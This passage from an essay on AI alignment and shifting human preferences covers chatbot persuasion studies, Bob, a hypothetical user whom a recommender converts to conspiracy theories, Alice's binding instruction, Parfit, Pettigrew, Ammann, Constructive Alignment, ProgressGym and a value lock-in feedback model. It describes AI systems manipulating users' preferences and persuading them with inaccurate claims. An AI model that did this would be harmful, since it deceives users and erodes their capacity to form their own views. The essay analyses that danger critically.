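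But disagreement may change people's opinions more than flattery does. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 33% for one that always agreed and 31% for a balanced one. The groups had fewer than 30 people each. Many people change their opinions after any discussion, as some did with the balanced chatbot, so researchers need a comparison group to measure the effect of the system's own opinions.

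### Whose preferences should count?

The simplest answer is to follow the person's present preferences. Adults normally decide for themselves, and a restaurant doesn't serve people what they liked ten years ago. But if only present preferences count, a system can justify anything by first changing the person's preferences to favor it. A defender of this view could reply that Bob has the right to choose his own videos now, but that his choice doesn't excuse the system for having converted him. This seems reasonable, but developers who accept it can't treat Bob's satisfaction as evidence that the system served him well, even though they can still obey his requests.

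The earlier self has a stronger claim to be followed when it expected the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always complies, people can't use it to protect themselves from temptation, but if it never does, one decision binds Alice for life, even if she later has good reasons to change her mind. One compromise is to let an earlier self bind later ones only against changes it expected, and only for a limited time. Alice knew she would have cravings, whereas Derek didn't know what being a poet would be like. But an assistant can't always distinguish a craving from a considered change of mind.

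Philosophers have also proposed giving some weight to each of a person's selves over time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a person's psychological connection to their past and future selves comes in degrees, which suggests that more distant selves might count for less. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew argues that people should base decisions on a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value.

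This looks like the discount factor that NS-DPO applies to old comparisons, but the reason is different. NS-DPO discounts them because they are poor evidence of what people want now. A philosopher who gives weight to past selves thinks past wishes matter in themselves, even if we know exactly what the person wants today.

Weighting has a problem when the system can influence the selves. Let $w$ be the weight of sceptical Bob and $1-w$ that of Bob the conspiracy theorist. Each video is then worth

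$$-100w + 100(1-w) = 100(1-2w)$$

so the system should show it if $w$ is below one half. If each self counts in proportion to how long it exists, converting Bob at the first of ten steps reduces $w$ to 0.1, and the conversion justifies itself. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, but not a related trick. If the videos made Bob so fanatical that he valued each at 1,000, the system should show them unless $w$ were above 0.91. One could give every self's rewards the same range, like voters with one vote each, but then a self with a mild preference would count as much as one in agony.

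Another approach is to follow changes that bring people closer to what they would want after careful reflection. The best-known version in AI alignment is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. This approach would explain why the piano lessons seem fine and the conspiracy theories don't.

But nobody can observe these ideal preferences, so a developer would have to rely on a model's estimate of them. Two people, or two versions of Bob, may also reflect carefully and still disagree. A more modest approach is to ask actual people which of their conflicting answers they stand by, after showing them what they were reading or discussing when they gave each one. Conspiracy theorists might still endorse their theories, especially if these explain why the sceptics can't be trusted.

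The remaining option is to judge a change by how it came about. The AI researcher Nora Ammann calls a change of values illegitimate when it damages a person's ability to take part in the process of changing their values. Lying to someone, hiding an intention to persuade or cutting off other sources of information would all do this. Giving good reasons wouldn't, even if the person ended up with very different values. The advantage of this test is that a developer can examine what the system did without deciding which values are better.

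The persuasion experiments show how hard that examination can be. The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information, which sounds legitimate. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The share of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people felt it had lied or made things up. People can therefore feel well informed and not object to a process that misled them, so someone else has to check the facts.

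A deeper objection is that everyone's values come from influences they didn't choose, such as parents, schools and friends. If all of these influences are illegitimate, no preference has any authority, and if they are legitimate, it's unclear what is wrong with a persuasive chatbot. But a developer can act on the clear cases without settling every one. Deceiving a user, for example, is wrong even if we can't say exactly how much influence parents should have. Scale also matters, because a friend influences a few people, while one model may talk to hundreds of millions and push them all in the same direction.

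### Should developers manage how preferences change?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a system cannot avoid influencing people's preferences, because people form many of them through interaction. They therefore treat alignment as a control problem, where the goal is to control the system's influence on how preferences develop. They argue that changes should be coherent, grounded in truth, endorsed on reflection and free of manipulation, and should leave people more able to act for themselves.

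They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. In Alice's case, fast food is a short-term want and better health is a goal. An assistant that tracked only her requests would follow the layer that changes fastest. The layers also help explain why measurements of drift can differ so much, since someone may want a different dinner every night while their values barely change for decades.

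Critics could say that this gives developers far too much power. Whoever defines "coherent" or "well-grounded" also decides which changes in people's preferences the system should encourage, and a company has commercial reasons to judge some changes healthier than others. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools, doctors and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. That is a fair reply to the claim that all such shaping is wrong, but schools and health services usually answer to governments or professional bodies. The proposal is easier to accept as a set of limits on what a system may do to people than as a description of what it should make them become.

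A system could also try to predict where values are going. In *ProgressGym* (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues train language models on texts from the 13th to the 21st century so that the models reflect the values of each period. They propose three tests of an alignment method: whether it can follow changing values, predict the next change, and handle the influence that people and models have on each other. Their motivation is that people in most past centuries accepted practices that now seem terrible, such as slavery, and our descendants may see some of our practices the same way.

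But a trend isn't necessarily progress, because public opinion can move in a direction that later generations regret. Texts from the 13th century also mostly record the views of the few people who could write. Forecasts can be wrong too, as the recent fall in US support for same-sex marriage shows. A developer can still use such a forecast without following it, for example to decide which of a model's values to review most often.

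The opposite danger is that values stop changing. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues suggest that this could happen through a feedback loop in which models learn views from people and people then pick up views from the models. They support the idea with simulations, a mathematical model and records of real conversations. In the records, the diversity of what users discussed dropped after the release of new versions of GPT. The simulations show that the loop could cause such a drop, but the drop in the records could have other causes, because a new version can attract different users or lead existing users to ask for different things.

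A small calculation shows why a developer might not notice the loop. Suppose a developer trained a model when 50% of people supported some policy, and support has since risen to 60%. Every month, people's support $p$ moves a share $a$ of the way towards the model's position $q$, and the developer moves the model a share $b$ of the way towards the public:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + a(q_t - p_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + b(p_t - q_t)$$

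The quantity $bp_t + aq_t$ never changes, so as long as $a$ and $b$ are small, both end up at

$$\frac{b \cdot 60 + a \cdot 50}{a + b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, public support settles at 55%, and half of the change is lost. If the developer never updates the model, support falls back to 50%. If $b$ is nine times $a$, support settles at 59%.

In all three cases the gap between the model and the public shrinks to zero, so the tracking error looks good even for the model that never changed. To see the difference, the developer would need to compare users with similar people who don't use the system. If nothing else had influenced those people, 60% of them would still support the policy.
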